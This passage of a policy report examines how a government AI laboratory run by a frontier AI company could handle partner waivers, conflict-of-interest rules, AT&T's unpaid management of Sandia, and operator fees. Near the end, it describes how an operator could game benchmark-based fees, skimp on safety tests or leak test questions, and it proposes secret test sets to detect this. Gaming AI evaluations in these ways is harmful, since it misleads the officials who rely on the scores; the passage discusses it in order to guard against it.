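Waivers may be easy to get, because the partners sell so much to the government. In 2022 the Defense Department chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion in total, and probably none of them would want to be known for blocking a national laboratory. Microsoft helped OpenAI put a model on a Los Alamos supercomputer while Microsoft's rights were still exclusive. Amazon reportedly went further by alerting officials to the weakness in Fable 5, even though it had invested in Anthropic.

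The reply is probably right that the partners would negotiate, but it is less convincing on price. Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended in September, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total. That quarter's revenue from OpenAI exceeded the whole ceiling of a defense contract that Microsoft shares with three competitors. Microsoft has also won favorable financial terms in return for earlier concessions. In October 2025, when it gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. When Microsoft gave up exclusivity in April, it stopped sharing revenue with OpenAI.

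Amazon or Google might ask for something similar, such as a promise that the laboratory would rent cloud computing from them. The department should not let an operator use public money to settle its own obligations.

A partner may also want the contract for itself. Google DeepMind could bid against Anthropic, and Google would then have to decide whether to sign a waiver that helped its competitor. Microsoft could face the same choice over OpenAI, since the October terms allow it to pursue AGI alone or with others. The department could make these waivers a condition of entering the competition, to prevent a partner from holding up a competing bid. It would have much less leverage after choosing a winner, when every week of delay would leave expensive chips idle.

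The waiver also has to cover future contracts. OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement twice in six months, and the example laboratory's contract would last five years. The operator should therefore promise not to grant anyone new rights that affect the laboratory, and to show the department any amendment to a partner contract before signing it.

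## Screening the company for conflicts of interest

Even with waivers from all its partners, an AI company may be a poor choice of operator if it can profit from the advice it gives the government. The company running the example laboratory would advise officials on AI while selling AI, and it would see information that its competitors could not. This is an organizational conflict of interest, which arises when a contractor's other interests could bias its work for the government or give it an unfair advantage, even if the contractor has done nothing wrong.

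### Three kinds of conflict

The two principles behind the current rules, in the FAR's *Subpart 9.5* (2026), are preventing conflicting roles that might bias a contractor's judgment and preventing unfair competitive advantage. The usual division of conflicts into three kinds comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears protests from companies that lose federal contracts. The Defense Department credits GAO's decision in *Aetna Government Health Plans* (1995) with first defining them. The FAR Council proposed formal definitions in January 2025 in *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (Federal Register, 2025).

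A contractor has unequal access to information when the government has given it information that other bidders lack and that could help it win a contract. If Google ran the laboratory, its staff might learn how much the Energy Department planned to spend on AI models next year, and Google's sales team could price its bid to match.

A contractor has impaired objectivity when it has a financial or other reason to give the government biased advice. Anthropic would be in this position if the department asked the laboratory whether to train its own model for reading chemistry papers or keep paying for Claude.

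Biased ground rules arise when a contractor's government work influences the requirements or selection criteria for another contract. For example, OpenAI's researchers might tell the department that any model it buys should have a feature that only OpenAI offers. This would be a conflict even if they sincerely thought the feature was essential.

A company can have a large advantage over its competitors without having a conflict of interest. Under the proposed rule, an advantage in a competition that comes from earlier work for the government is a "natural advantage" and is fair. The current FAR also has an exception that lets a company supply new equipment even if it developed the equipment and wrote specifications from that work, because the government wants the most advanced firms to do development and expects them to build on what they know. An operator that developed a model at the laboratory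 could use this exception to argue that it should be free to sell the government a successor.

### What the contracting officer does

The contracting officer, who signs for the government, must look for conflicts as early as possible and deal with any significant ones before the contract is awarded. The officer starts with government files and public sources, such as business directories and the financial press. If a significant conflict seems likely, the officer writes an analysis, drafts a notice to bidders and any necessary contract clause, and sends them to the chief of the contracting office for approval before the government asks for bids.

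The officer can avoid, neutralize or mitigate the conflict. The FAR does not define these terms, but in practice officials avoid a conflict by changing the work or excluding a company, so that the conflict never arises. They neutralize it by restricting what the company may do later, usually by banning it from bidding on related contracts. The ban must last for a reasonable period and end on a specific date or at an identifiable event. They mitigate it by making it less harmful, for example with a firewall, which keeps information inside one group of staff, or a recusal, in which the company stays out of a particular task.

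If none of this is enough, the officer can ask for a waiver. The request must describe the extent of the conflict, and the agency head or a senior delegate must decide that applying the rule would not be in the government's interest. Without a waiver, the officer must award the contract to the apparent winner unless it has a conflict that cannot be avoided or mitigated. Before withholding the award, the officer must give the company the reasons and let it respond. An official therefore cannot reject an AI company just because its business appears to create a conflict.

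### The stricter duty of a research center

The example laboratory would also be a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), which must be "free from organizational conflicts of interest". This requirement is in a different part of the FAR, and the waiver described above covers only the rules in Subpart 9.5. To excuse the laboratory from this requirement, a sponsor would probably need a formal deviation from the FAR, which is harder to justify than the waiver.

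The more sensible reading of the duty is that the center itself must be free of conflicts, and that the sponsor must separate it from its parent well enough to keep it so. A literal reading might exclude every frontier AI company, but *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* expressly allows industrial firms to run these centers, and industrial firms have other business. For example, a subsidiary of Honeywell has run Sandia since 2017, while Honeywell sells aerospace equipment to the Defense Department. The separation would be harder for an AI company than for Honeywell, because the laboratory and the parent would make the same kind of product.

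The clause that matters most to these companies bans the center from competing for federal contracts. Under *35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements*, the sponsor is "not required" to extend the ban to the parent or its other subsidiaries.

Suppose Anthropic runs the laboratory through a subsidiary, and in 2029 the Defense Department asks for bids on a model for planning supply routes. The laboratory could not bid, but Anthropic could if the Pentagon's supply chain designation allowed it. Anthropic could also keep selling Claude to hospitals and banks, because the ban covers only federal requests for proposals. The Energy Department could use the sponsoring agreement to keep the parent company out of federal competitions too, but few AI companies would be likely to sign such an agreement.

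Unless its sponsor restricts this, the laboratory may also answer requests for information, the questions that agencies ask before they decide what to buy. Its answers could shape a contract that its parent company later wins. The department should require its own approval before the laboratory sends any answer.

The exemption for parents does not let them use the laboratory's knowledge to compete. The FAR says it is "not the Government's intent" that an FFRDC use privileged information or facilities to compete with the private sector. The Energy Department's clause, *Federally funded research and development center sponsoring agreement* in the Code of Federal Regulations, is firmer and says the contractor "shall not" do this. Laboratory engineers could not use the government's chips to tune Claude for the Pentagon's competition, or tell Anthropic's sales team what a rival supplier had charged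 the department.

However, the clause binds only "the Contractor". If Anthropic set up a subsidiary to sign the contract, the clause would arguably not bind Anthropic itself. The department should require the parent company to sign as well.

### The Energy Department's other clauses

The department's acquisition rules have long dealt with parent companies more directly. They require management and operating (M and O) contracts to include a conflict clause that restricts how the people running the facility deal with the parent company and its affiliates. The restrictions must cover the parent's access to the facility, the transfer of technical information out of it, and other advantages of holding the contract.

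The department's standard conflict clause, on which the M and O version draws, defines the contractor to include its affiliates. It has three main effects:

- The company cannot take part in later department contracts that stem directly from its work, for a number of years that the contracting officer sets.
- Without written approval, it cannot use the department's unpublished information for any private purpose.
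- It cannot compete for department work on the basis of that information until six months after the contract ends or until the information becomes public, whichever comes first.

The department can respond to a breach by ending the contract for default and disqualifying the company from related work. The FFRDC rules let the parent compete for federal contracts generally, but this clause would keep it out of some Energy Department contracts. An official should confirm the clause's current wording, since the department amended its supplement to the FAR in 2024 and has since been adopting the rewritten FAR part by part.

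### A reform that has not arrived

Congress passed an act in December 2022 to modernize the conflict rules. According to Inside Government Contracts' *The Proposed FAR Rule on OCIs* (2025), the act told the FAR Council to write new standards but set none itself. The council had proposed new rules once before, in 2011, and withdrew that proposal ten years later.

The January 2025 proposal would move the conflict rules from Part 9 of the FAR, on contractors' qualifications, to Part 3, on business ethics. It would also give officials standard clauses to replace those they now have to draft themselves. Bidders would disclose their conflicts and how they planned to manage them. The government would make any approved mitigation plan part of the contract, and the company would report new conflicts as they appeared.

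The proposal's most important change for an AI company is that a contracting officer could accept some risk of impaired objectivity without a waiver. The officer would have to find that the government could manage the risk and that the benefit of hiring the company outweighed it. An official who badly wanted a frontier company's expertise could easily reach that conclusion. The proposal offers no such option for unfair competitive advantage.

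The wider rewrite of the FAR left all this out. Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, a law firm's guide, notes that the new Part 3 did not implement the proposal and that the council planned to issue a policy later. In September 2025, the council's regulatory agenda in the Federal Register (2025) still listed the rule. A further proposal for Part 3 followed in June 2026, but Greenberg Traurig's *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity-Specific Process* mentions no new rules on organizational conflicts in it. In July, four senators from both parties (Peters, Grassley and colleagues, 2026) complained that the rule was two years late and asked for a timeline. The council does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December.

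The old conflict-of-interest rules still apply, with light edits. The contents list in *Part 9—Contractor Qualifications* (2025), a comparison of the old and new text by the law firm Schwabe, shows that the rewrite kept Subpart 9.5. Fox Rothschild calls the changes to Part 9 mostly minor. The Defense Department has used the new version since February 17, 2026, under its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9* (2026). The council formally proposed a new Part 9 in September.

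Subpart 9.5 leaves the wording of conflict clauses to the contracting officer, who could copy the proposed clauses on disclosure and mitigation into the laboratory's contract without waiting for the reform. The contract should also provide for changes in the law, because the White House budget office describes a plan to review the FAR's rules at least every four years (OMB 2026).

### How a mitigation plan fares when a rival challenges it

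Companies that lose a competition can protest to GAO or sue in the Court of Federal Claims. A rival of the winning AI company would almost certainly do so, because $50 billion would be at stake. A timely protest to GAO normally stops work for up to 100 days, about 5 percent of the laboratory's five-year contract.

The most useful precedent involves ITT, an engineering company that the Defense Information Systems Agency chose to advise the military on use of the radio spectrum. ITT also made equipment that used the spectrum, and a competitor, Alion Science and Technology, protested. In January 2006 GAO upheld the protest because the agency had not properly examined how much of ITT's advice would affect its own products and those of its competitors. The agency then studied the work in more detail and relied on a plan to give the tasks that posed a conflict to subcontractors behind a firewall.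 Alion protested again, but GAO accepted the arrangement that September.

The firewall worked in that case because someone other than ITT would do the conflicted work. GAO had explained in *Aetna* that a firewall inside a company does almost nothing about impaired objectivity. Employees who cannot see the sales department's files still know that the same company pays their salaries.

Courts are reluctant to overrule a contracting officer who has studied a conflict of interest. In *Axiom Resource Management v. United States* (2009), a trial judge had rejected an officer's plan for dealing with the conflicts of a Lockheed Martin subsidiary on a military health contract. The federal appeals court reversed the decision because such plans must be judged on their facts and the officer has considerable discretion. In *Turner Construction v. United States* (2011), which concerned an Army hospital,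 the same court required "hard facts", not mere suspicion, before a company could lose its contract over a conflict.

Before awarding the contract, the department should go through the laboratory's planned work and record, for each task, whether the result could affect the operator's products or a rival's and, if so, who else would do the work. If a tenth of the work posed a conflict, the department would need to find another organization for about $1 billion of work a year, which seems feasible. If half of it did, a different operator would make more sense.

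### Four conflicts at the example laboratory

The table shows whether each remedy would cure four conflicts that the laboratory's operator is likely to have.

| Conflict | Firewall | Recusal | Ban on later bidding | Sale of the business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It sells models to the sponsor | No | Yes | Yes, at a high price | Yes, but excessive |
| It helps write safety tests for its own products | No | Yes | No | Yes |
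| It sees rivals' confidential models | Mostly | Yes, if another body handles them | No | Yes |
| It learns from classified data what to build next | Partly | Partly | Only for government sales | Mostly |

Selling the business means selling the company's commercial models. For OpenAI or Anthropic, those models are nearly the whole company, and a buyer would probably want the researchers too. An official who thinks a sale is necessary should therefore choose another operator.

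### Selling models to the sponsor

Suppose the Energy Department spends $300 million a year on commercial models for its other laboratories, a third of it on models from the company that runs the AI laboratory. If the department asks the laboratory which models to buy, the staff have impaired objectivity. The FAR forbids hiring a contractor to evaluate its own offers, or a competitor's, without proper safeguards.

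The best remedy is for the company to recuse itself and let the department's own staff, or another national laboratory, compare the products and choose the supplier. Banning the company from selling to the department would also work, but the company would lose $100 million a year, as much as it would earn from a 1 percent fee.

The AI laboratory might also want to buy from its parent company. The department's purchasing rules have allowed M and O contractors to do this if the laboratory's purchasing staff are independent of the parent, the terms match those for an outside supplier, and the contracting officer has approved procedures that permit real competition. The laboratory should therefore be able to buy its parent's model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but it could not choose that model by default.

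A breach would show up in the department's purchases. If the company's share of the department's spending rose from one third to two thirds after the laboratory began giving advice, that alone would not suggest bias, because the company might have released a better model. The department should therefore repeat the comparison with the companies' names removed, and treat a change in ranking as a sign of bias.

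### Writing safety tests

Suppose the government asks the laboratory to write tests that measure whether a model can break into computer networks, and uses the scores to decide which models officials should examine before release. The operator's next model would be subject to those tests. Its staff could leave out the kinds of attack their own model was best at, or write tests that would make a rival's model look especially dangerous.

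The FAR covers a closely related case, in which a contractor helps an agency process licence applications from an industry the agency regulates. The agency should prohibit the contractor from advising any applicant during the work and for a reasonable time afterwards. An operator that writes the tests would have a worse conflict of interest, because it would itself be an applicant. Congress had a similar case in mind in 2022, after it emerged that the consulting firm McKinsey had worked for both the Food and Drug Administration and makers of opioid painkillers. The proposed rule includes examples of contractors whose employees work at the same time for a regulator and a company it regulates.

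The operator should have no part in writing or scoring these tests. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models, could do that work using the laboratory's chips. A firewall within the company would not help, because the test writers already know whose products they will be testing. A ban on bidding would not help either, because the company would gain from releasing a product sooner rather than from winning a contract.

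An alternative is to invite several companies to help. The FAR lets competing manufacturers refine a specification together under government supervision and still supply the product. Involving several companies would make it harder to favor one over another, but they would all share an interest in easy tests.

To detect a breach, officials could give every model a second, secret set of tests written outside the laboratory. If the operator's model does much better on the laboratory's tests than on the secret ones, while rival models score about the same on both, somebody has probably shaped the laboratory's tests to suit the operator's model or leaked the questions to the people training it.

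### Seeing rivals' models

The government might ask the laboratory to examine a competitor's model before release, which could require access to the model's weights or details of its training. The FAR's example is a company that studies lasers for an agency and receives confidential information from other laser firms. The company must sign an agreement with each firm to protect the information, and may use it only for the study, not to supply lasers to the government. In advisory work, the contracting officer must get copies of these agreements.

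A firewall can provide most of the protection needed, because the danger is that information will pass from one group of people to another. The examiners would need their own offices and computers, the system would log every file they opened, and no manager with commercial duties could supervise them. They should also wait before returning to the parent company's product teams. Most product details go out of date in months, so a year would be long enough for those, but training methods can stay useful for longer.

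Rivals might still refuse to cooperate. Anthropic would be reluctant to hand its weights to a laboratory run by OpenAI, however good the firewall, and the government has no general power to make it do so. Sending rivals' models to another national laboratory would protect those companies better and probably persuade more of them to take part.

The access logs would reveal careless breaches. A rival could also train its model to give an odd but harmless answer to an unusual question, and then put that question to the operator's next product. If the product gave the same answer, that would be good evidence of copying. This would not catch an examiner who remembered a training method and described it to a colleague.

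### Learning from classified data

The last conflict is the hardest to control. Suppose the laboratory's managers read an intelligence report that a Chinese developer spent $1 billion on a new training method and gave up. One of them then cancels a similar project at the parent company. The company has avoided an expensive mistake that its competitors may still make, even though the manager disclosed no secret and copied no file.

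The ordinary conflict rules may not cover an advantage the company has gained in the commercial market, because they address unfair advantage mainly in competition for federal contracts. An official should rely instead on the broader FFRDC duty, which forbids using privileged information to compete with the private sector, and on the Energy Department's clause, which forbids using unpublished information for private purposes.

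A firewall would keep documents out of the parent company's offices, but people would still remember what they had read. It would work better if nobody who approved the parent's research plans could see the laboratory's classified results. People who had seen them could also recuse themselves from related commercial decisions, although a manager who kept withdrawing from meetings might reveal something. A ban on bidding would prevent the company from selling the government a product based on the classified results, but not from selling it to other customers.

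The government could also remove the advantage by giving the same information to other developers with security clearances. Officials in ordinary competitions often fix unequal access by sending all bidders the documents that one of them has seen. The government could share intelligence reports this way only when doing so would not endanger the source.

A breach would leave little evidence, so the company could deposit a dated copy of its research plans with an independent custodian every few months. An inspector with clearance could then look for sudden changes soon after a classified discovery. AI companies drop projects all the time, so a single change would prove little, but several such changes, all made by managers with access to the laboratory, would justify an investigation.

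### Whether the law bars a frontier AI company

The law does not bar a frontier AI company from running the laboratory merely because it sells AI. Industrial firms may operate FFRDCs, their parent companies may keep competing for federal work, and a contracting officer can reject the winning bidder only over a conflict that nobody can avoid or mitigate. The strongest argument for barring such a company is the literal duty to be free of conflicts, but if that duty excluded any company with related business, the exemption for parent companies would have little purpose.

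The law requires the department to set conditions before it signs the contract. It would have to remove the operator from decisions about the operator's own products, protect rivals' secrets by written agreement, and forbid the parent company to use information gained through the laboratory. A plan that relied only on firewalls would be vulnerable to a protest, because firewalls do not resolve impaired objectivity.

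The answer also depends on what the laboratory is for. If it mainly trained models for science and network defense, the operator would have to recuse itself from only a small part of the work. If it mainly tested commercial models, the operator would have to recuse itself from most of the work, and a contracting officer could properly exclude every company that sells such models.

The department could ease the legal problem by giving the laboratory an M and O contract without FFRDC status. The ordinary conflict rules would still apply, but officials could waive them. This would be lawful but probably unwise, because the laboratory would no longer be bound by the duty that best covers commercial misuse of classified information unless the department wrote that duty into the contract.

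## Setting the fee: AT&T's unpaid management of Sandia

A company that accepts these restrictions on its business will ask what it gets in return. AT&T ran Sandia for 44 years without a fee, and advocates of a public-spirited AI laboratory could reasonably cite that arrangement as their best example.

### How AT&T came to run Sandia

Sandia began in 1945 as a division of Los Alamos that assembled bomb parts near Albuquerque, New Mexico. After the war, the Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of the Energy Department, inspected the weapons laboratories and found that the stockpile of atomic bombs it had counted on did not exist. The commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, decided that turning the bomb into a proper military weapon was necessary and would take factory managers as well as scientists.

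The University of California, which ran Los Alamos, wanted to give up Sandia. *Contracting in the National Interest* (Furman 1988), a history that Sandia published while AT&T still ran the lab, reports that the university's regents argued that a university should not be involved with weapons production in peacetime. Leading scientists at Los Alamos also thought an industrial company would do the job better. The commission and the military asked Mervin Kelly, executive vice president of AT&T's Bell Telephone Laboratories, to study the question, and he agreed that an industrial company would do better.

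In May 1949, after considering various firms, Lilienthal and the military recommended AT&T, which had both a research arm, Bell Laboratories, and a manufacturing arm, Western Electric. The choice would be hard to defend under today's conflict-of-interest rules, because a senior AT&T manager had advised the government on what kind of operator it needed.

Lilienthal asked President Truman to write to AT&T and gave him several drafts. Truman (1949) chose one and told AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, that the company could "render an exceptional service in the national interest".

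Wilson worried most about an antitrust suit that the Justice Department had filed that January to separate Western Electric from AT&T. Yet another part of the government now wanted to hire the two companies together. When Lilienthal visited him at home on May 30, Wilson also said that AT&T already had a lot of defense work and would take on Sandia only without profit or fee. Furman suggests that Wilson feared bad publicity, since critics had accused companies such as DuPont of profiting from war.

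In June, Justice Department officials told the commission's lawyers that they saw no antitrust reason to avoid AT&T. Wilson then asked for a record showing that the government had approached AT&T and not the reverse, and for a statement he could show stockholders. According to Sandia Lab News' *Timeline shows key negotiations that launched Sandia Lab* (2019), he formally accepted on July 1, seven weeks after Truman's letter.

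### The contract and what AT&T supplied

The commission's chief negotiator, General James McCormack, wanted to pay AT&T a fee so that the commission could criticize the work and hold the company responsible for its mistakes. Fred Lack of Western Electric refused the fee and asked for freedom from detailed rules in exchange for working unpaid. The contract therefore required little more than "good industrial practice".

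The government reimbursed all costs, except those arising from willful misconduct or bad faith by the corporation's controlling officers. It also agreed to pay if the work injured people or damaged property, even if the contractor had been negligent. Western Electric set up a subsidiary, Sandia Corporation, with $1,000 of capital, which the subsidiary put into savings bonds.

AT&T supplied few of Sandia's staff. When it took over on November 1, 1949, only 14 of the 1,742 employees came from its companies. The number rose to about 70 in 1953 and was 13 of 8,200 in 1987. But these people held many of the top jobs, and AT&T could lend Sandia an accountant, a purchasing expert or a lawyer for as long as the laboratory needed one. AT&T also supplied a way of working. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia and Its Management Contractor*, the government modeled the laboratory on Bell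 Laboratories, where researchers had to design things that a factory could make.

The contract limited what AT&T could earn indirectly. The government decided what happened to Sandia's inventions, but gave AT&T a nonexclusive licence to the resulting patents. Until 1983, AT&T could not profit from selling anything to Sandia except communications equipment.

### What AT&T gained or avoided

AT&T may have hoped that running Sandia would help it in court. Wilson wrote in a memo that Lilienthal had hinted that the Justice Department would not press its suit. In his letter of acceptance, Wilson also pointed out that the suit would destroy the relationship between Western Electric and Bell Laboratories that qualified AT&T for the job.

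Furman doubts there was a trade, because the Justice Department neither dropped the suit nor granted AT&T's request to postpone it. She also credits AT&T with a tradition of public service, as one would expect in a laboratory's account of its own operator.

But AT&T kept Western Electric when the case ended in 1956 with a consent decree, an agreement that a court enforces. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, attribute this outcome to intense lobbying by the Defense Department, which considered AT&T vital to national defense. The decree required AT&T to license its 7,820 existing patents without royalties and stay out of every industry except telecommunications.

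It is impossible to say how much Sandia contributed to this result. The website History of Computer Communications lists Sandia, AT&T's missile work and an air defense project as reasons the military found the company indispensable. The missile work alone might have been enough. Still, while AT&T managed Sandia without pay, the military helped it keep a subsidiary that made more than 90 percent of the country's telephone equipment. If managing Sandia helped AT&T keep that subsidiary even slightly, it would have been worth far more to the company than a fee.

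### Why AT&T gave up the contract

AT&T announced in May 1992 that it would not seek another contract, and left Sandia at the end of September 1993. Sandia's president, Al Narath, gave several reasons in Sandia Lab News' *AT&T's Departure* (1992). AT&T had lost its monopoly when the government broke it up in 1984, so it had to compete for customers, and bad publicity from weapons work could drive some of them away. The Energy Department was managing its laboratories more closely, which left an operator with less to contribute. Sandia also had experienced managers by then, and other companies could do AT&T's job.

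Furman reports that AT&T first showed interest in sharing Sandia's technology after the breakup, when the company could enter new industries. In the month AT&T announced its departure, Sandia signed its first two joint research agreements with the company. They were worth $49 million in total, including other partners' contributions, and covered circuit boards and a method of making computer chips (Sandia Lab News' *AT&T, SEMATECH Agreements Boost Sandia's CRADA Total* (1992)).

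### Whether an AI company would do the same

AT&T's record shows that a large commercial company can run a government laboratory for decades without a fee. Most of the praise of its management comes from interested parties, such as Sandia and New Mexico's senators, but the government kept renewing the contract. Whether an AI company would do the same depends on how closely its circumstances resemble AT&T's.

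For most of its time at Sandia, AT&T was a regulated monopoly, so it lost no customers when a few good managers moved to New Mexico. Regulators also let it charge enough to cover its costs and earn a return. OpenAI and Anthropic could lose customers within months if a rival released a better model. Alphabet's position is closer to AT&T's because its advertising business can support other work, but Google DeepMind still has to compete.

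AT&T had little commercial use for what Sandia produced. Its telephone customers didn't need bomb parts, and after 1956 the decree kept it out of other industries where Sandia's research might have been useful. All three AI companies, by contrast, sell what the example laboratory would make.

**A government with leverage.** This condition clearly holds today. The government has restricted Anthropic's models through export controls and excluded the company from defense contracts. Alphabet's position resembles AT&T's under Wilson, since a federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search.

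Leverage is a poor substitute for the other two conditions, though. A company that accepts a contract out of fear can obey its terms and still send its weaker researchers to the lab. It may also gain leverage of its own, as AT&T did when the Defense Department took its side against the Justice Department. Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic shows that officials who punish an unwilling company can lose in court.

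The size of the request matters too. AT&T had 70 people at Sandia in 1953, roughly one for every 8,500 of the 598,000 people its companies employed in 1956. If the example laboratory needed a third of an AI company's best researchers, the company would be giving up far more than AT&T did.

AT&T's unpaid management of Sandia is weak evidence that a frontier AI company would manage a laboratory without a fee. When AT&T had to compete and could use Sandia's research, it began joint projects with the laboratory and then gave up the contract.

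### What later operators earned

The operators that followed AT&T took small fees. Martin Marietta, which became part of Lockheed Martin in 1995, was due to receive $10.3 million in its first year, about 0.8 percent of Sandia's $1.3 billion budget.

By fiscal 2012, Lockheed Martin could earn a fee of up to $27.8 million a year, and it received $27.1 million, according to *Sandia National Laboratories* by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that oversees the weapons laboratories. The maximum was still $27.8 million under the terms for fiscal 2015. In December 2016, Honeywell's subsidiary won the next contract, worth $2.6 billion a year (Schneidmiller 2017, *No Protests Filed Against Sandia Lab Contract Award*). Lockheed Martin's maximum fee was about 1.1 percent of that amount.

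Since 2002, Sandia's operators have spent $1.4 million of their fee each year on local communities, according to *From Nuclear Weapons to Global Security* (Olmstead and Johnson, 2024). That would have been about 5 percent of Lockheed Martin's fee.

A fee of around 1 percent was enough to attract defense and industrial companies. Operating Sandia also gave them contact with its scientists and some of its prestige. Sandia Lab News' *Sandians Show How Atoms Move, Create Super-hard Aluminum* (1992) listed both among the attractions for a new operator.

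### The fee at the example laboratory

Anthropic took in about $183 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. The table compares three possible fees with that income. Its last column assumes that the company moves 200 researchers to the laboratory and that the government pays their salaries.

| Fee | Amount per year | Time Anthropic needs to take in as much revenue | Fee per researcher moved |
|---|---|---|---|
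| 0 percent | Nothing | None | Nothing |
| 1 percent | $100 million | 13 hours | $500,000 |
| 5 percent | $500 million | Less than 3 days | $2.5 million |

The last column gives the break-even point. At a fee of 1 percent, the company loses money if each researcher would otherwise have added more than $500,000 a year to its profit, after their pay. AI companies already pay some researchers millions of dollars a year, so the best ones surely add more than that. At 5 percent, the company might break even on many of them, though probably not on the few who decide how it trains its next model.

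If the company spent the laboratory's whole $10 billion budget on its own business, at Anthropic's adjusted operating margin of 11 percent, it would earn about $1.2 billion in profit on about $11.2 billion in revenue. That profit is 12 times the 1 percent fee and more than twice the 5 percent fee.

This comparison exaggerates what the company gives up by running the laboratory. To earn the $1.2 billion, it would have to invest $10 billion in chips and staff and might lose that money, whereas the government pays for everything at the laboratory. If the company can still get all the chips it wants, the fee is extra income. The company does give something up when the laboratory takes resources it cannot replace, such as experienced researchers or chips that a supplier would otherwise have sold to it.

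Raising the fee from 1 to 5 percent would cost the government $400 million a year, or $2 billion over the contract, enough for one large training run. That would be worth it if it brought much better researchers, but a higher fee alone would not require the company to send them.

### Working for no fee

An unpaid operator looks trustworthy, and it has no financial reason to make the laboratory bigger than it should be. But McCormack's objection still applies, because a sponsor that pays no fee can't withhold it when the work is bad, and can only complain or look for another operator.

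An unpaid company is also likely to want concessions like those AT&T asked for, which were freedom from detailed rules and protection from liability. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that an accident at the AI laboratory, such as a model damaging a hospital network, leads to claims of $5 billion. Protection against those claims is worth about $100 million a year, as much as a 1 percent fee. The protection also gives the company less reason to be careful. The government may have to offer some protection anyway, but it should make the company pay part of any loss caused by its negligence.

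### Fixed and performance fees

A fixed fee is the same whether the year goes well or badly. The operator gains nothing by manipulating a test score or hiding a delay, but it also gains nothing that year by doing better work, so its main incentive is to win the next contract.

The fee should be set in dollars, not as a percentage of actual spending, because a percentage would reward the operator for spending more. Sandia National Laboratories puts its fiscal 2025 funding at $5.77 billion, more than double the yearly value of the contract that Honeywell's subsidiary won in 2016. A percentage fee would also have more than doubled, even if management had not improved.

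A performance fee depends on the sponsor's judgment of the work. At Sandia, officials set criteria in a plan and grade the operator against them after the year ends (NNSA's *SNL FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report* (2026)). The grades are usually high. In fiscal 2012, Lockheed Martin received only a "Good" for operations but still earned 97.5 percent of the available fee, missing out on about $700,000. For fiscal 2025, most of NNSA's contractors earned "Excellent" or "Very Good" ratings, and award fees were near or above 90 percent, according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025*. The contractors may have deserved these results, but a fee they nearly always receive gives them little reason to improve.

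NNSA relied less on performance fees for a time. Jacobson (2014), in *In Sandia Extension, NNSA Ups Available Fixed Fee*, reported that NNSA raised Lockheed Martin's fixed fee from $18.3 million to $25 million and cut the performance fee from $9.8 million to $2.8 million. The total hardly changed, but the share that depended on performance fell from about 35 percent to 10 percent.

Performance fees would be especially risky at an AI laboratory because its staff could improve many measurements without improving the work. If the fee depended on benchmark scores, staff could train the model on similar questions. If it depended on finishing a model by June, they would be tempted to shorten the safety tests, and if it depended on having few security incidents, they might report fewer. Officials should wait to grade the work until they have seen it used, and should grade it with tests that the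 operator has not seen.

Even then, the money would matter little to the parent company. If the whole 1 percent fee depended on performance and the department withheld a fifth of it, Anthropic would lose $20 million, less than three hours' revenue. The same amount would matter much more to the people running the laboratory, since it would come to $200,000 each if divided among 100 managers and senior researchers.

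### Rewards other than money

An AI company may gain more from what it learns at the laboratory than from its fee. If a $2 billion training run had already failed there, the company could avoid repeating it and save more than it would earn from a 5 percent fee over three years. It would therefore have a reason to propose experiments that answer its own questions.

A good reputation costs the government nothing, and it could help the company recruit people who want to do public service. But the company would be reluctant to lose it, so it might play down an accident or describe an ordinary model as a breakthrough. Being associated with the laboratory can also hurt the company when customers dislike the work, as AT&T found.

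Chips and electricity are easier to value. Suppose the laboratory spends $6 billion a year on compute and lets the operator use a tenth of it for commercial work. That share is worth about $600 million, more than the 5 percent fee, and the operator would profit whenever the government's projects left chips idle. A company that could build its own data center beside the laboratory and share its power supply might choose a site that suited its business better than it suited the government's work. If the department allows either arrangement, it should charge the market price and offer rival companies the same terms.

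The most dangerous reward is lenient treatment by regulators, because it could be worth billions of dollars and nobody would have to write it down. Lilienthal's hint to Wilson is a warning. The department should state in the contract that running the laboratory gives the company no protection in antitrust, safety or export control cases, and its officials should keep a record of any conversation in which the company raises such a case.

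For the example laboratory, a sensible starting offer would be $100 million a year, $80 million of it fixed and $20 million tied to performance. The contract should require the company to pass the performance money on to the laboratory's staff. If no good company accepts, the department could raise the offer to as much as $500 million, but it should pay the additional money only for months in which researchers it has approved by name are working at the laboratory.

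## Keeping the company's own business from steering the laboratory

An operator that earns a good fee can still put its own interests ahead of the laboratory's. In the best-documented example, when Lockheed Martin ran Sandia, the laboratory's managers spent federal money on a campaign to keep the company's contract from being opened to competition.

### Sandia's campaign for a new contract

Lockheed Martin ran Sandia through a subsidiary, Sandia Corporation, whose contract was due to expire on September 30, 2012. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Attempts by Sandia National Laboratories to Influence Congress and Federal Officials* (2014) describes how the laboratory's managers tried to extend it. A presentation dated March 16, 2009 set out two plans. Plan A was to persuade the new Obama administration to extend the contract by seven years, with the possibility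 of another 12. If that failed, Plan B was to help Lockheed Martin win a competition for the contract, partly by trying to influence the criteria for judging the bids. The contract was then worth about $2.4 billion a year.

The managers took advice from three consultants. One was a firm headed by Heather Wilson, a former member of Congress from New Mexico, and the other two were former officials of NNSA, Sandia's sponsor. Sandia paid Wilson's firm $226,378 under its consulting agreement, according to the full version of the Department of Energy Inspector General's report. The other two agreements had ceilings of $25,000 and $300,000.

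According to notes from a meeting on March 31, 2009, the firm advised Lockheed Martin to "aggressively lobby Congress, but keep a low profile". The notes also mention approaching the "friends and family" of Steven Chu, then Secretary of Energy. Wilson told the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit news organization, that she had never contacted federal officials about the extension.

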